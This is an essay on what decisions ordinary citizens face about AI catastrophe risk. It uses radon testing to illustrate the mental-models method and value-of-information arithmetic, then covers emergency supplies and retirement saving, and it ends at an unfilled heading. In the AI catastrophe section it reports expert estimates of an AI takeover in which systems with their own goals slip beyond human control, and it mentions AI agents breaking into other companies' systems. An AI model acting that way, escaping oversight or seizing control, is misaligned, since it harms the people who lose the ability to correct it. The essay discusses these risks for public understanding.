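# What decisions ordinary citizens actually face about AI catastrophe risk

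## How risk messages are built around decisions, and why AI is a hard case

Risk communication is the practice of giving people the information they need to make a good decision about a possible harm. Radon, for example, is a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses, where nobody can see or smell it, and it is a leading cause of lung cancer. A homeowner who learns this can act on it. She can buy a test kit, leave it in the house for a while and post it to a laboratory, which sends back a reading. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public page *Radon Publications, Webinars, and Videos* recommends fixing the house at 4 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per litre of air or more, and considering a repair between 2 and 4. The agency knows of no safe level of exposure, so a reading of 1 still carries some risk, but it is below the level at which the agency suggests spending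 money on a repair. The usual repair is a pipe and a fan that draw the gas from under the floor and release it outdoors.

A message for this homeowner can be short. She needs to know that her house might have radon, how to test for it, what the reading means, and that a contractor can lower the level. The leaflet can leave out nearly everything else physicists know about radon, because it wouldn't change what she does.

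### The mental-models method

About thirty years ago, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University turned this way of choosing content into a procedure they called the mental-models method. A mental model here is the set of beliefs a person uses to work out how a hazard arises and what would change it. The method compares experts' mental models with those of the message's intended readers, then closes the gaps that matter for a decision.

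In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe five steps for building a risk message. The analyst first asks members of the audience about their goals and options, then asks scientists what they know that is relevant to those options, and goes back and forth between the two groups. The analyst then draws an influence diagram, which is called the expert model once it is finished. It uses arrows to connect the factors that affect the outcomes of the decision. An arrow means that knowing one factor should change a prediction about another, as knowing someone's age changes the prediction of severe COVID-19. For radon, arrows would run from the soil and the cracks in the foundation to the level of gas indoors, and from there to lung cancer, with another arrow from smoking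 to lung cancer.

The third step is open-ended interviews, in which people explain the hazard in their own words while the interviewer uses the diagram to guide the questions. The analyst then compares people's beliefs with the expert model, and either may need correcting. In Kenya, researchers used the method to find out why farmers rejected a disinfecting dip for poultry carcasses. The experts had not known that shoppers avoided dipped carcasses for fear of the chemicals, and they had to add this factor to their model. The writers draft the message only in the last step. Readers from the target audience say their thoughts aloud as they go through the draft, and the writers revise it and test it again.

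*Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), an early trial of the method, used what it called a "decision-analytic framework" to compare three brochures about radon in homes. Readers thought aloud, solved problems and took a true-false test that let them indicate how unsure they were. The problems suit the method's purpose because a reader could remember every fact in a brochure and still not know what to do about a radon reading of 3.

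### The mistake about radon

The radon interviews revealed a belief that the experts had not expected. According to Morgan and Fischhoff, people assumed that radon in a house was a long-lasting contaminant, like the poisons at toxic waste dumps covered by the US Superfund clean-up programme. In fact the problem is easy to fix, because radon has a half-life of under four days and the house soon clears once a contractor stops new gas from coming in.

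This error mattered because it made testing seem pointless. Suppose a homeowner believes that a contaminated house stays contaminated. If a test shows that her house is clean, she carries on as before. If it shows contamination, she owns a house she can neither live in happily nor sell honestly, and she can do nothing about it short of moving out. Given her belief, it is sensible not to buy a test kit, and more facts about lung cancer would frighten her further without making her more likely to test. Learning that radon can be fixed would change her mind, because a high reading would then lead to a repair. The test would be worth roughly what the repair would save her, multiplied by the chance that she needs it.

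Ann Bostrom, one of the researchers on the radon work, describes a related mistake in *Risk Perceptions* (1997). Some people think that exposure comes mainly from industrial or mining waste, when for most people the main source is gas from ordinary soil. This mistake affects the same decision, because someone who lives nowhere near a mine concludes that she doesn't need to test her home. By contrast, a homeowner who gets radon's half-life wrong by a factor of ten is no worse off, provided she knows that the radon in her house will clear. The method can distinguish errors that matter from those that don't only when there is a decision for them to affect.

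Bostrom also warns that stressing how severe a risk is without explaining how anyone can control it may cause undue worry. Explaining what to do without conveying that the danger is serious may produce complacency.

Radon messages present a clear decision, but they often fail to persuade people to act. *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests* (Timmons and Lunn, 2023), a trial with 3,500 households in high-radon areas, reports that most people do not test their homes even when offered a free kit. In the early 1990s, 39% of people in Georgia had never heard of radon, according to a survey that Bostrom cites, so they could not have decided whether to test. It would therefore be unfair to expect most readers of a message about AI to act on it, since radon messages do not achieve that either. The fair comparison is whether readers have a choice to make.

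### AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe here means mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI, whether through misuse or the system's own behavior. In late 2026, some of the people closest to the technology think it may be near. Paul Christiano, who invented the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals run things as humans do now, and that people could no more stop them than a private person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die (Wells 2026, *Driverless*,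 an account of his lectures in Toronto). Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Others who know the field well disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work on which today's AI rests, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said that recent incidents of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems were preventable and came from badly designed containment (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The cognitive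 scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks, but has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would get from a motive and great intelligence to killing everyone (Marcus 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss, but thinks that disasters such as AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure deserve debate.

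The two estimates look alike, but Christiano's is about losing control within a year, and Hubinger's is about everyone dying within ten. Both are personal judgements, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to count, as epidemiologists could count lung cancers among miners who had breathed radon. Christiano's view carries some extra weight because he has changed his mind. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes. The doubters do not all doubt the same thing. Lambert dismisses extinction, but he counts a biological attack carried out with AI's help among the risks worth debating, and such an attack would be an AI catastrophe if it killed enough people.

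Christiano's figures are also conditional. He puts the risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, given in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), likewise assumes that nobody slows down. If he is right, the danger depends heavily on what certain people choose to do over the coming months, and a message built around a decision needs to identify those people.

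### The argument against using the method

The people who can act on AI risk do not seem to be the readers of a public leaflet. Nobody sells a kit that measures a household's share of the risk, which, whatever its size, is much the same for every house in the street. No agency has set a level at which to act, and there is no contractor to call. Christiano addresses his recommendations to AI developers. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, and he told his interviewer that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, as Constantin reports. An engineer at either company could act on that, but it is harder to say what a bus driver could do.

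The public is getting the estimates anyway. Hubinger's post had 37.2 million views when Marcus reproduced it about a day after it went up. Readers learned that a senior insider puts the odds of extinction above one in ten and that his company has no plan yet, but not what they could do about either. Hubinger was answering a former colleague and had no reason to include public advice, but his post is very close to the kind of message Bostrom warned about in 1997, which describes how severe a risk is but not how to control it. LeCun told Forlini that such talk from company heads is "incredibly destructive for everybody", including the frightened public. His complaint would have some merit even if his own estimate of the risk were far too low, because it concerns the effect on people who cannot act on what they hear.

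These considerations suggest a short argument that the mental-models method has no place here.

1. A message about a hazard should serve a decision that its audience faces.
2. Ordinary people face no decision that bears on AI catastrophe.
3. So the mental-models method does not apply to messages for ordinary people about AI catastrophe.

The conclusion follows because the analyst starts by asking the audience about their options. If they have none, the analyst cannot tell which science is relevant, and there is no choice whose outcomes the influence diagram could show. Comparing expert and lay beliefs would still turn up differences, probably hundreds, but the analyst could not tell which ones matter. Somebody could still teach the public about AI, as schools and museums teach them about volcanoes. Morgan and Fischhoff treat that kind of general education as separate from risk communication,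 which builds on it.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as a "decision". The radon case suggests a narrow reading, in which a decision is a choice about protecting one's own household. But people have also used the method for collective choices. Authorities in British Columbia used it to help foresters and residents plan prescribed burns together, and no household sets that policy alone. Bostrom gives the example of people who believe that eliminating spray cans would do much to slow global warming. The harm in that mistake is political, since it can lead people to support a measure that won't work. If "decision" includes choices like these, premise 1 is easy to accept, but premise 2 then has to rule out votes and public pressure as well as anything done at home. On the narrow reading, premise 2 is far more plausible, but premise 1 no longer describes how people use the method. The argument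 needs the word to mean the same thing in both premises, and much of its appeal may come from switching between the two meanings without readers noticing.

The doubtful word in the second premise is "bears", because a choice and AI catastrophe can be connected in two ways. The choice can change how likely a catastrophe is, as a vote might, however slightly. The risk of catastrophe can also change which choice makes sense. Someone who believed Christiano's numbers might reconsider a thirty-year savings plan, even though nothing she did with the money would affect the chance of a takeover. Premise 2 denies both connections, and each denial needs different evidence.

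People can also object to premise 2 on political grounds. Stanciuc reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI of this kind. Someone who agrees with Coxon could grant that ordinary people have no say at present and want to change that. A message might then be useful to people who do not yet face a decision, if it helped them gain a say.

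## What it means to face a decision

A person faces a decision when she has at least two options whose results differ in something she cares about. Doing nothing counts as an option, so one alternative is enough. For example, a homeowner looking at a radon kit in a shop faces a decision, because whether she buys it could affect her lung health and her savings.

People often have views and feelings about a hazard without facing any decision about it. Aristotle's distinction between choice, wish and opinion in *Nicomachean Ethics* is still useful here. We can wish for the impossible, such as never dying, and for things outside our control, such as a particular athlete winning, but nobody chooses these. We can hold opinions about anything, and we judge them by whether they are true. Choice concerns means that are in our power. Aristotle remarks that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution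 for the Scythians, a distant people whom Sparta did not govern.

A person can hold the opinion that AI companies should slow down, or wish that the engineers would be careful, without having anything to decide. How much someone worries also doesn't reliably show whether they have a choice to make. In *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, Timmons and Lunn (2022) asked 1,700 adults in Ireland about radon on scales from 1 to 7. On average, people rated their worry at 3.7, the likelihood that their own home had high levels at 2.9, and the likelihood of a severe effect if it did at 5.2. The researchers asked separately whether people would test for radon, which those ratings don't determine.

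Aristotle also counts what our friends can bring about as possible for us, since the effort starts with us. By the same reasoning, civic action is possible for us too, meaning a step that affects a risk only by influencing a collective decision. A voter cannot pass a law alone, but she can ask her representative to support one. A voter in Ohio can try to influence American AI law this way. A voter in Portugal is closer to Aristotle's Spartan, who doesn't deliberate about how the Scythians should be governed because he can't affect it.

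A decision also differs from a plan. Princeton University's *What is a decision?* lists several senses of the word, including one that the decision scientist Ron Howard proposed in 1966, "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Someone who plans to write to her senator hasn't made a decision in Howard's sense until she gives up an evening to write the letter, because only then has she used time she can't get back.

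### Four tests

Everyone faces decisions all day, most of them about things like lunch. A message about a hazard needs a decision that has something to do with the hazard and that information could improve. Four tests pick out such decisions:

1. The option is open to this person.
2. It affects the risk, or her exposure to it.
3. Some information she could obtain might change her choice.
4. The result matters by her own aims.

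The words "this person" exclude options that only someone else can choose. For example, a tenant may have no right to drill through the floor for a radon pipe, no matter how high the reading is.

"Exposure" covers both the chance that the harm reaches a person and how much she stands to lose. A woman who spends her savings at forty has less to lose from an AI takeover in her old age, so decisions about money can count as decisions about AI catastrophe risk.

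Some decisions are open and effective, yet no information would help with them. A passenger should fasten her seat belt whether the chance of a crash on this trip is one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million, so she doesn't need to know the chance, though she may need a reminder.

The test about aims matters because the same facts can support different choices. Price and Gelman (2004), in *Should you measure the radon concentration in your home?*, estimate that lifelong exposure to 20 picocuries of radon per litre raises a male non-smoker's risk of lung cancer from under 0.6% to about 6%, and a male smoker's from 7% to 32%. They argue that different households should make repairs at different radon levels.

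They also work out what value of a life would justify the EPA's threshold of 4 picocuries. An average household at that level can expect 0.02 deaths from radon over thirty years, and a repair costing about $2,000 halves that figure. The repair therefore prevents 0.01 deaths, so it breaks even if a life is worth $200,000. Canada's threshold at the time, 20 picocuries, implied a value of only $22,000. Scientists can estimate the 0.02 if they assume that risk rises linearly with exposure. How much a life is worth is a question about aims, and a homeowner might reasonably choose a higher value than either government.

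### What a radon test is worth

Decision theory has a standard way to measure whether information could change a choice. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the person's own aims. The expected utility of an option is the average over its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Then:

Value of information = expected utility of choosing after the signal − expected utility of the best choice made without it

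The signal is whatever she learns, such as a test result or an expert's estimate. If she would make the same choice after every possible signal, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

This radon example uses illustrative figures and money in place of utility. Suppose 6% of homes have high radon, leaving one of them unrepaired costs its owner 10,000 in expected harm, and a repair costs 1,500 and eliminates the harm. Suppose also that the radon test is perfectly accurate. The table leaves out the price of the test.

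| What the owner does | Cost if radon is high (6%) | Cost if radon is normal (94%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Repair without testing | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Test, and repair only if high | 1,500 | 0 | 90 |

Without a test, her best choice is to do nothing, at an average cost of 600. With the test, she pays for a repair only in the 6% of cases where she needs one, so her average cost falls to 90. She should therefore buy the test if it costs less than the difference, 510.

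These figures are close to real ones. Price and Gelman also find that 6% of American homes exceed the action level, and EPA's *A Citizen's Guide To Radon* says nearly one in fifteen. A test cost about $25. The loss of 10,000 is harder to check because it depends on the value of a life. If a life is valued at $200,000, Price and Gelman's estimates imply a loss of that size for an average household at about 10 picocuries.

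The value of the test depends on what the owner believes beforehand. If the homeowner thinks radon can't be fixed, the repair is no longer an option in the table, and the test is worth nothing because she expects to lose 600 with or without it. Timmons and Lunn note that many people confuse radon with carbon monoxide and expect it to cause headaches. Someone who believes that and feels well will also see no value in the test, because she will think she already knows her radon level is low.

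The test's value also depends on how likely the owner thinks it is that her home has high radon. In the Irish study, the predicted share of homes with high radon was 5% in lower-risk areas, 10% in moderate ones and at least 20% in high-risk ones. With the same illustrative costs, the test is worth 425 to an owner who puts her chance at 5%, and 850 at 10%. At 20%, repairing without testing is better than doing nothing, and the test is worth 1,200 because it would probably save her an unnecessary repair. The test is worth most at 15%, where repairing without testing and doing nothing have the same expected cost, and its value falls to zero as she becomes certain either way.

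Real tests also make errors. A short-term kit measures only a few days, and radon levels vary with the weather. Suppose the kit catches 90% of high homes and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. An owner who repairs whenever it flags her house now faces an average cost of 282, so the test is worth 318. If it wrongly flagged a third of normal homes, a high reading would raise her chance of a radon problem only to just under 15%. That is too low to justify a repair, so the test would not be worth the money either. Price and Gelman find that if every American home were tested once with a short-term kit and every owner acted on the result, it would cost $21 billion and save 55,000 lives over thirty years, but most of the repairs would go to homes without substantially raised levels. Gelman, Krantz and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of Local Decisions Using Hierarchical Modeling*, estimate that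 a rule tailored to house type and location could save as many lives as the official advice for about 40% less.

The formula gives the value of information for making a choice, but that value is a poor guide to whether people will seek the information out. A kit costs about €40 in Ireland, well below any of the values above except zero, yet few people test even when the kit is free. Some doubt that their own home is affected, and some would rather not receive news that obliges them to act. Clearer information about the odds can help. In the Irish experiment, 72% more people were willing to test after seeing the best map than after seeing the official one, and maps that gave a frequency, such as one home in five, worked better than maps that called an area high-risk. However, the experiment measured only what people said they would do, and actually testing takes more effort.

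### One option, and then two

Suppose a woman's only option regarding AI catastrophe is to carry on as she is. She thinks the best available estimate of the risk is equally likely to turn out to be 1% or 10%, so for now she treats the risk as 5.5%. She counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000,000 units on her own scale.

Before she hears the estimate, her expected loss is 55,000. Afterwards it will be either 10,000 or 100,000, which also average 55,000, so the estimate has no value for her decision. Hearing 10% might upset her for weeks, and it would give her a more accurate picture of the world, but she would still do what she was already going to do. The same would be true if the estimate were 50%. Christiano's remark that the risk is more like 10% than 1% therefore doesn't help her decide, even if he is exactly right.

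Now suppose she can also take civic action by spending some evenings pressing for AI regulation, which she counts as a loss of 60 in the same units. Assume, very generously, that her effort would remove one thousandth of whatever risk there is. Her effort is then worth 10 if the risk is 1%, so she should stay at home, and 100 if the risk is 10%, so she should go. Her threshold for acting is a risk of 6%, where the benefit equals the loss.

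At her starting estimate of 5.5%, she stays at home. If she then hears 10%, she acts and is 40 better off than if she had stayed. If she hears 1%, she still stays at home. The two estimates are equally likely, so the news is worth 20 to her on average.

The news has this value only because the two possible estimates fall on opposite sides of her threshold. If she valued her evenings at 5 instead of 60, she would act at either 1% or 10%, and the estimate would again be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if she valued them at 200, because she would stay at home in both cases. A true and alarming message that the risk is higher than people expected can therefore be useless to most of its readers, because some would act anyway and others wouldn't act at either figure.

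No private citizen is likely to remove a thousandth of the risk. How much she removes depends on the pivotal probability, the chance that one person's action changes the collective result, which is usually tiny. But a loss of 1,000,000 may be far too small for someone who cares about strangers, since the catastrophe could kill billions of them. The first correction lowers the value of acting and the second raises it, and we can't tell from the example which is larger.

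A reader may need only enough precision to tell which side of her threshold the risk falls on. If her threshold is 6%, she doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 10% or 30%, but she does need to know whether to believe people like Christiano or people like LeCun, because their estimates fall on opposite sides of it. In *Risk*, a 1989 guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff observes that people in a risk controversy need to understand some of the science, even if all they learn from it is that a rough idea of the risk's size is enough to take part.

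The most valuable news may be about whether acting would help, rather than about the size of the risk. Suppose the woman is already sure that the risk is 10%, but believes that pressing for regulation achieves nothing. Like the homeowner who thinks that radon can't be fixed, she would have no reason to act even if she learned that the risk was 100%. If she learned instead that spending her evenings on this would remove a thousandth of the risk, she would do it, and gain 40.

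### When to act, which option to take, what else to try

In the decisions discussed so far, the options were already given. In a 2014 paper on communicating scientific uncertainty, Fischhoff and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Alex Davis distinguish three kinds of decision that call for different information: when to act, which of several fixed options to take, and what new options to create. In Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the paper, someone watching for a sign that it is time to leave before a hurricane faces the first kind, and a patient comparing treatments faces the second. People learning how something works so that they can come up with options face the third.

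Someone deciding when to act already knows what she will do and is waiting for a signal. She needs to know exactly what the signal is, because "flood" or "tumour" can mean something narrower to a specialist than to her. She also needs to know how often it gives false alarms. Fischhoff and Davis warn that people tend to judge advice about when to act by how things turned out. If a mayor evacuates a town and the storm then turns out to sea, the decision may have been wise, but people will probably criticize it. Homeowners concerned about radon can use the EPA's action level as their signal. A citizen who has resolved to campaign for a pause "when AI gets dangerous" has no comparable signal, so she may never reach that moment or may find that she has already passed it.

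Someone choosing among fixed options needs to know how each one is likely to turn out and how good the evidence is. The evidence can mislead in ways outsiders would not guess. Fischhoff and Davis cite an experiment in which households received weekly postcards telling them they were in a study of electricity use. Their consumption fell by 2.7% that month, as much as other trials had credited to real energy-saving programmes. A ballot with two candidates is a fixed-option decision. A voter who cares about AI needs to know how the two would differ in office, which a general account of how AI might escape control would not show.

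To find a new way to reduce a danger, a person needs the general account of what causes it, because each cause is a place where somebody might intervene. Fischhoff's 1989 guide reproduces a diagram that traces the causes of a car crash. It runs from the need for food, through a shopping trip by car and a loss of control, to a head-on collision, head injuries and death. Between the stages it marks measures that could break the chain, including public transport, warning signs, barriers between the lanes, seat belts and emergency medical care. A driver can act on some of these herself. She has to persuade a highway authority to build a barrier, and she may not think of asking for one until she sees the whole chain.

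This third kind of decision matters for AI catastrophe because people with no good option can still decide whether to look for one or leave the matter alone. Those who agree with Coxon that companies should not settle the question by themselves have a reason to look. Aristotle's point about friends also applies, since people who form a group for this purpose can do things that none of them could do alone.

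The category needs a limit, though, because almost any fact about AI might help someone think of an option. The test of what is open to this person provides a reasonable one. A message for people looking for options should explain the parts of the causal chain that they could influence, alone or through others. For ordinary citizens, that might include who can lawfully stop a training run and who appoints them, but probably not how the training algorithm works.

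### Wanting to understand a danger one cannot affect

Someone could accept all this arithmetic and still object that it ignores people's desire to understand what might kill them, whether or not they can prevent it. A patient with an incurable illness usually wants to know what it is, and a doctor would be wrong to withhold the diagnosis because no treatment depended on it. If AI might end the world, an ordinary person may feel owed an explanation, even if she can do nothing with it.

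One reply is that cases like the patient's often involve a decision that is easy to miss. She may write a will, or visit her sister this year instead of next. These choices do not affect the illness, but they affect how much she loses to it, which is enough to meet the test about exposure. This reply applies to many cases, but not to a patient who has already put her affairs in order and simply wants to know.

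The formula can account for someone who values understanding for its own sake. Utility measures how good an outcome is to the person concerned, so if she would rather be informed than ignorant, being informed has utility of its own. Timmons and Lunn asked participants for the most they would pay to learn their home's radon level for certain. Their answers may include money for curiosity or peace of mind as well as for a better choice about repairs. Being informed can also have negative utility, since some people would pay not to know. Their wishes count too, and are a reason to offer explanations to those who ask before broadcasting them to everyone.

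Once understanding is an aim, however, the mental-models method loses much of its usefulness, because there is no decision by which to rank readers' mistakes. A reader's error about radon's half-life matters as much as she minds being wrong about it. The analyst can still interview people about what puzzles them and watch readers work through a draft to see whether it answers their questions. That would be worth doing, and it would produce better explanations than guesswork. But it is closer to the general education that Morgan and Fischhoff distinguish from risk communication, and it should be judged by the standards of good teaching.

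People who can't affect a danger now may be able to later. Suppose the woman with one option has a one-in-five chance of getting the civic option next year, with too little notice to look anything up. The estimate that was worth nothing to her is now worth a fifth of 20, or 4, if it is still accurate when she needs it. AI changes so fast that a risk estimate may not stay accurate for a year. An understanding of what the danger is and who can reduce it is likely to last longer.

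## Private protection and life plans

AI could cause a disaster that a household can prepare for, such as a week without electricity, but it could also cause human extinction, which a household can do almost nothing about. Criminals might use an AI model to shut down a power grid or a card network, or to design a virus, and many people would live through the emergency that followed. Preparation helps mostly in disasters where a working society will still exist when the household's supplies run out.

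### Emergencies a household could survive

Governments already advise people on emergencies like these, whatever the cause. In November 2026 the European Commission published guidelines asking households to manage alone for the first three days of a crisis. Euronews' *72 hours without help* (2026) lists what they need: food, water and medicine, a packed evacuation bag and an emergency plan. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list notes in *EU objavio upute građanima* (2026).

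Sweden asks people to plan for at least a week. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Basics of home preparedness* explains that society will have had time to gather its resources by then, though the agency doesn't promise that the crisis will be over. Krisinformation.se's *Home preparedness*, which collects advice from several Swedish authorities, gives quantities. *Payments Report 2026*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, adds advice on how to pay. The table applies this advice to two emergencies that AI might cause.

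| What to keep | If power or payments fail | In an engineered pandemic | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, 3 to 5 litres per person per day | Essential if the pumps stop | Little use while the taps run | A week, at 21 to 35 litres each |
| Food that needs little or no cooking | Essential | Lets the household stay at home | A week |
| Prescription medicine | Useful if pharmacies close | Saves a trip among sick people | A month |
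| 1,000 kronor (about $100) in cash per adult | Useful in any shop that is open | Little use | About a week of essential shopping |
| Cards from two networks, with PINs | Useful if one network or the internet is down | Little use | As long as shops can take cards |
| Battery or wind-up radio | Official news, such as where to collect water | Official news | Indefinitely, if it winds up |
| Camping stove, sleeping bags, warm clothes | Useful, above all in winter | Little use | Until the fuel runs out |

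A week of food lets a family stay indoors while doctors work out how a new virus spreads. But pandemics last for months or years, so after the first week the family will have to go shopping or have food delivered. Krisinformation.se's list includes hand sanitiser but no masks, so a household worried about a virus would want to add them.

Stored supplies work best in emergencies too small to count as AI catastrophes. A week without power in a rich country would kill relatively few people. A three-month outage could kill very many, and a week's supplies would cover less than a tenth of it. A prepared household would still be better off than unprepared neighbours. It also wouldn't need help in the first days, which would leave more for people who can't manage alone. This is one of the Swedish agency's main reasons for asking households to store supplies.

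Keeping such supplies passes the four tests, but the decision depends little on information about AI. The Swedish agency's page *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war* mentions cyberattacks alongside war and extreme weather, and the same water and radio are useful in all three. A family that has prepared for a winter storm is therefore also prepared for an AI-assisted attack on the grid. The useful facts are practical, such as how much water to store.

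Many people haven't prepared. Euronews' *Europe wants households ready for crises. What if you can't prepare?* (2026) cites a University of Latvia survey in which only 8% felt prepared. In Sweden, just over 40% of households keep the recommended cash at home, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). A lack of money and space explains part of this. The EESC's *European Preparedness Union Strategy*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil groups, supports the 72-hour goal but stresses that preparedness varies with social and economic conditions. For people who can't store a week's supplies, the Swedish agency suggests a cheap radio, a few filled bottles and getting to know the neighbours.

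### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Suppose an emergency kit costs 200 and has a 5% chance, over its life, of saving its owner 6,000 in an emergency. It saves 300 on average, so it is worth buying. Now add some chance of extinction, which the buyer counts as a loss of 1,000,000 whether or not she owns the kit. This gives her no stronger reason to buy it, however terrible extinction would be. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) give the general rule that outcomes your choice doesn't affect should not influence your decision.

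Stockpiles, shelters and relocation fail the second test here because they do not change a person's exposure to the risk. A stockpile supports people until help arrives, but extinction would leave nobody to provide it. Public shelters suit attacks that end, and Krisinformation.se tells people not to expect to stay in one for more than a few days. Moving house can reduce exposure to radon because levels differ between buildings, but moving to rural New Zealand would not put a person out of reach of an AI system that controlled the world's armies and factories.

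A few people might survive in a well-stocked refuge while nearly everyone else died. This is most plausible for a virus, which may burn out and let a group that had avoided all contact come out again. The group would need supplies for months or years and would have to isolate itself before anyone knew how bad the outbreak was, which few families can do. Waiting would not help against a hostile AI, because a permanent loss of human control would continue after the food ran out.

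Most of the experts who discussed resilience in a wider survey also said that individual "grit" would not be enough and that institutions had to act first. The survey, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), covered 386 experts, who were not a random sample, and concerned everyday life with AI more than catastrophe. Its suggestions for individuals include thinking before deferring to an AI system, spending less time on screens and building friendships in person. These may well be good for people, and knowing the neighbours would help in a blackout, but none of them would protect anyone from an AI takeover.

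### Money for a retirement thirty years away

A person who can't reduce the risk may still have reason to plan around it. For example, a woman of 35 might be deciding whether to put $1,000 into a pension fund that she will draw on at 65. If the fund grows by 5% a year after inflation, she will have about $4,320 by then. Suppose she accepts a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, close to the figure Hubinger gave, and ignores ordinary causes of death.

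If the danger ends after ten years, she has a 90% chance of being alive to spend the money, and the $1,000 is worth $3,890 on average. If she faces the same 10% risk of dying in each of the three decades, her chance of reaching retirement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, and the average falls to $3,150. This is equivalent to earning 3.9% a year instead of 5%. The average would fall below the original $1,000 only if her chance of dying before retirement exceeded 77%.

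She can't decide how much to save from the average alone, because an extra dollar matters more to her when she has less money. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to her well-being. Suppose that on this assumption she would save 20% of her income if AI posed no danger. The table shows how much she should save at different levels of risk, and how much she would lose by ignoring the risk and still saving 20%.

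| Chance that AI kills her before retirement | Share of income to save | Cost of ignoring the risk, as a share of today's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | none |
| 10% | 18.4% | 0.1% |
| 27% | 15.4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 3% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 16% |

If the risk of AI catastrophe is 10%, someone saving for retirement should save slightly less than she otherwise would. If she never hears that estimate and doesn't adjust, she loses about $1 of every $1,000 she spends. Whether the risk is 1% or 10% therefore hardly matters for her pension, though it would matter a great deal if she had good reason to believe the risk was 90%.

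Some people expect AI to make saving pointless even if it goes well. The online essay *Rational retirement plans* argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within twenty years, and that savings will then be wasted if humanity is doomed and hardly needed if it isn't, because a dollar will buy so much. Elon Musk made a similar prediction in January 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026). In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), the economist Allison Schrager expects AI to make Americans richer but not to suspend the laws of economics. In one of her scenarios, reprinted by Jewish World Review, AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, and retired people still have to pay human carers for health care and help at home.

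Schrager's objection identifies a gap in the essay, which considers extinction and abundance but few of the outcomes between them. AI could make a country much richer without making every pensioner rich. According to Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?*, all seven finance and AI experts whom Business Insider consulted advised people to keep saving, partly because the gains might not reach everyone.

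### How people have changed their plans

A few people have stopped saving because they expect catastrophe. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) that he puts no money into his workplace pension because he doesn't expect the world to be around. He told The Public's Radio that the end could come in a couple of years or a dozen. Given those beliefs, his choice makes sense, as the bottom row of the table suggests. But Soares warns about AI for a living, so his choice is poor evidence of what most people do.

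Expected job loss seems to be a more common reason. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked workers about AI and their finances in a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household, conducted in December 2024 and December 2025. Their *Worker survey* (2026) reports that fear of losing a job to AI grew sharply over the year and that more workers expected to save less.

That result is slightly surprising, because someone who expects to lose her income has a reason to save more while she still earns it. One of the bank's two briefs, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, discusses this motive and finds that high living costs strengthened the effect of job fears. A worker may want to save more but expect to have less money to set aside. Fear of catastrophe, by contrast, is a reason to want less savings. Since a drop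 in saving could come from either fear or from high living costs, it can't show by itself that people expect to die.

Other surveys have the same problem. InvestmentNews' *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds* reports a June 2026 poll of 2,032 Americans in which 47% of those not yet retired doubted that they would ever fully retire. It attributes this to a combination of living costs, longer lives, economic uncertainty and AI's effect on jobs. People also doubted the point of saving before AI was much of a worry. In a Fidelity study reported by Fortune (2022), after two years of pandemic and unrest, 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement "until things return to normal".

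Some people who fear that AI will take jobs still plan for the future. Fortune (2026) interviewed a worker named Segal who expects AI to displace most people's jobs and wonders how they will live. He has also been asking AI chatbots how to save for his retirement.

### Children, training and what to do first

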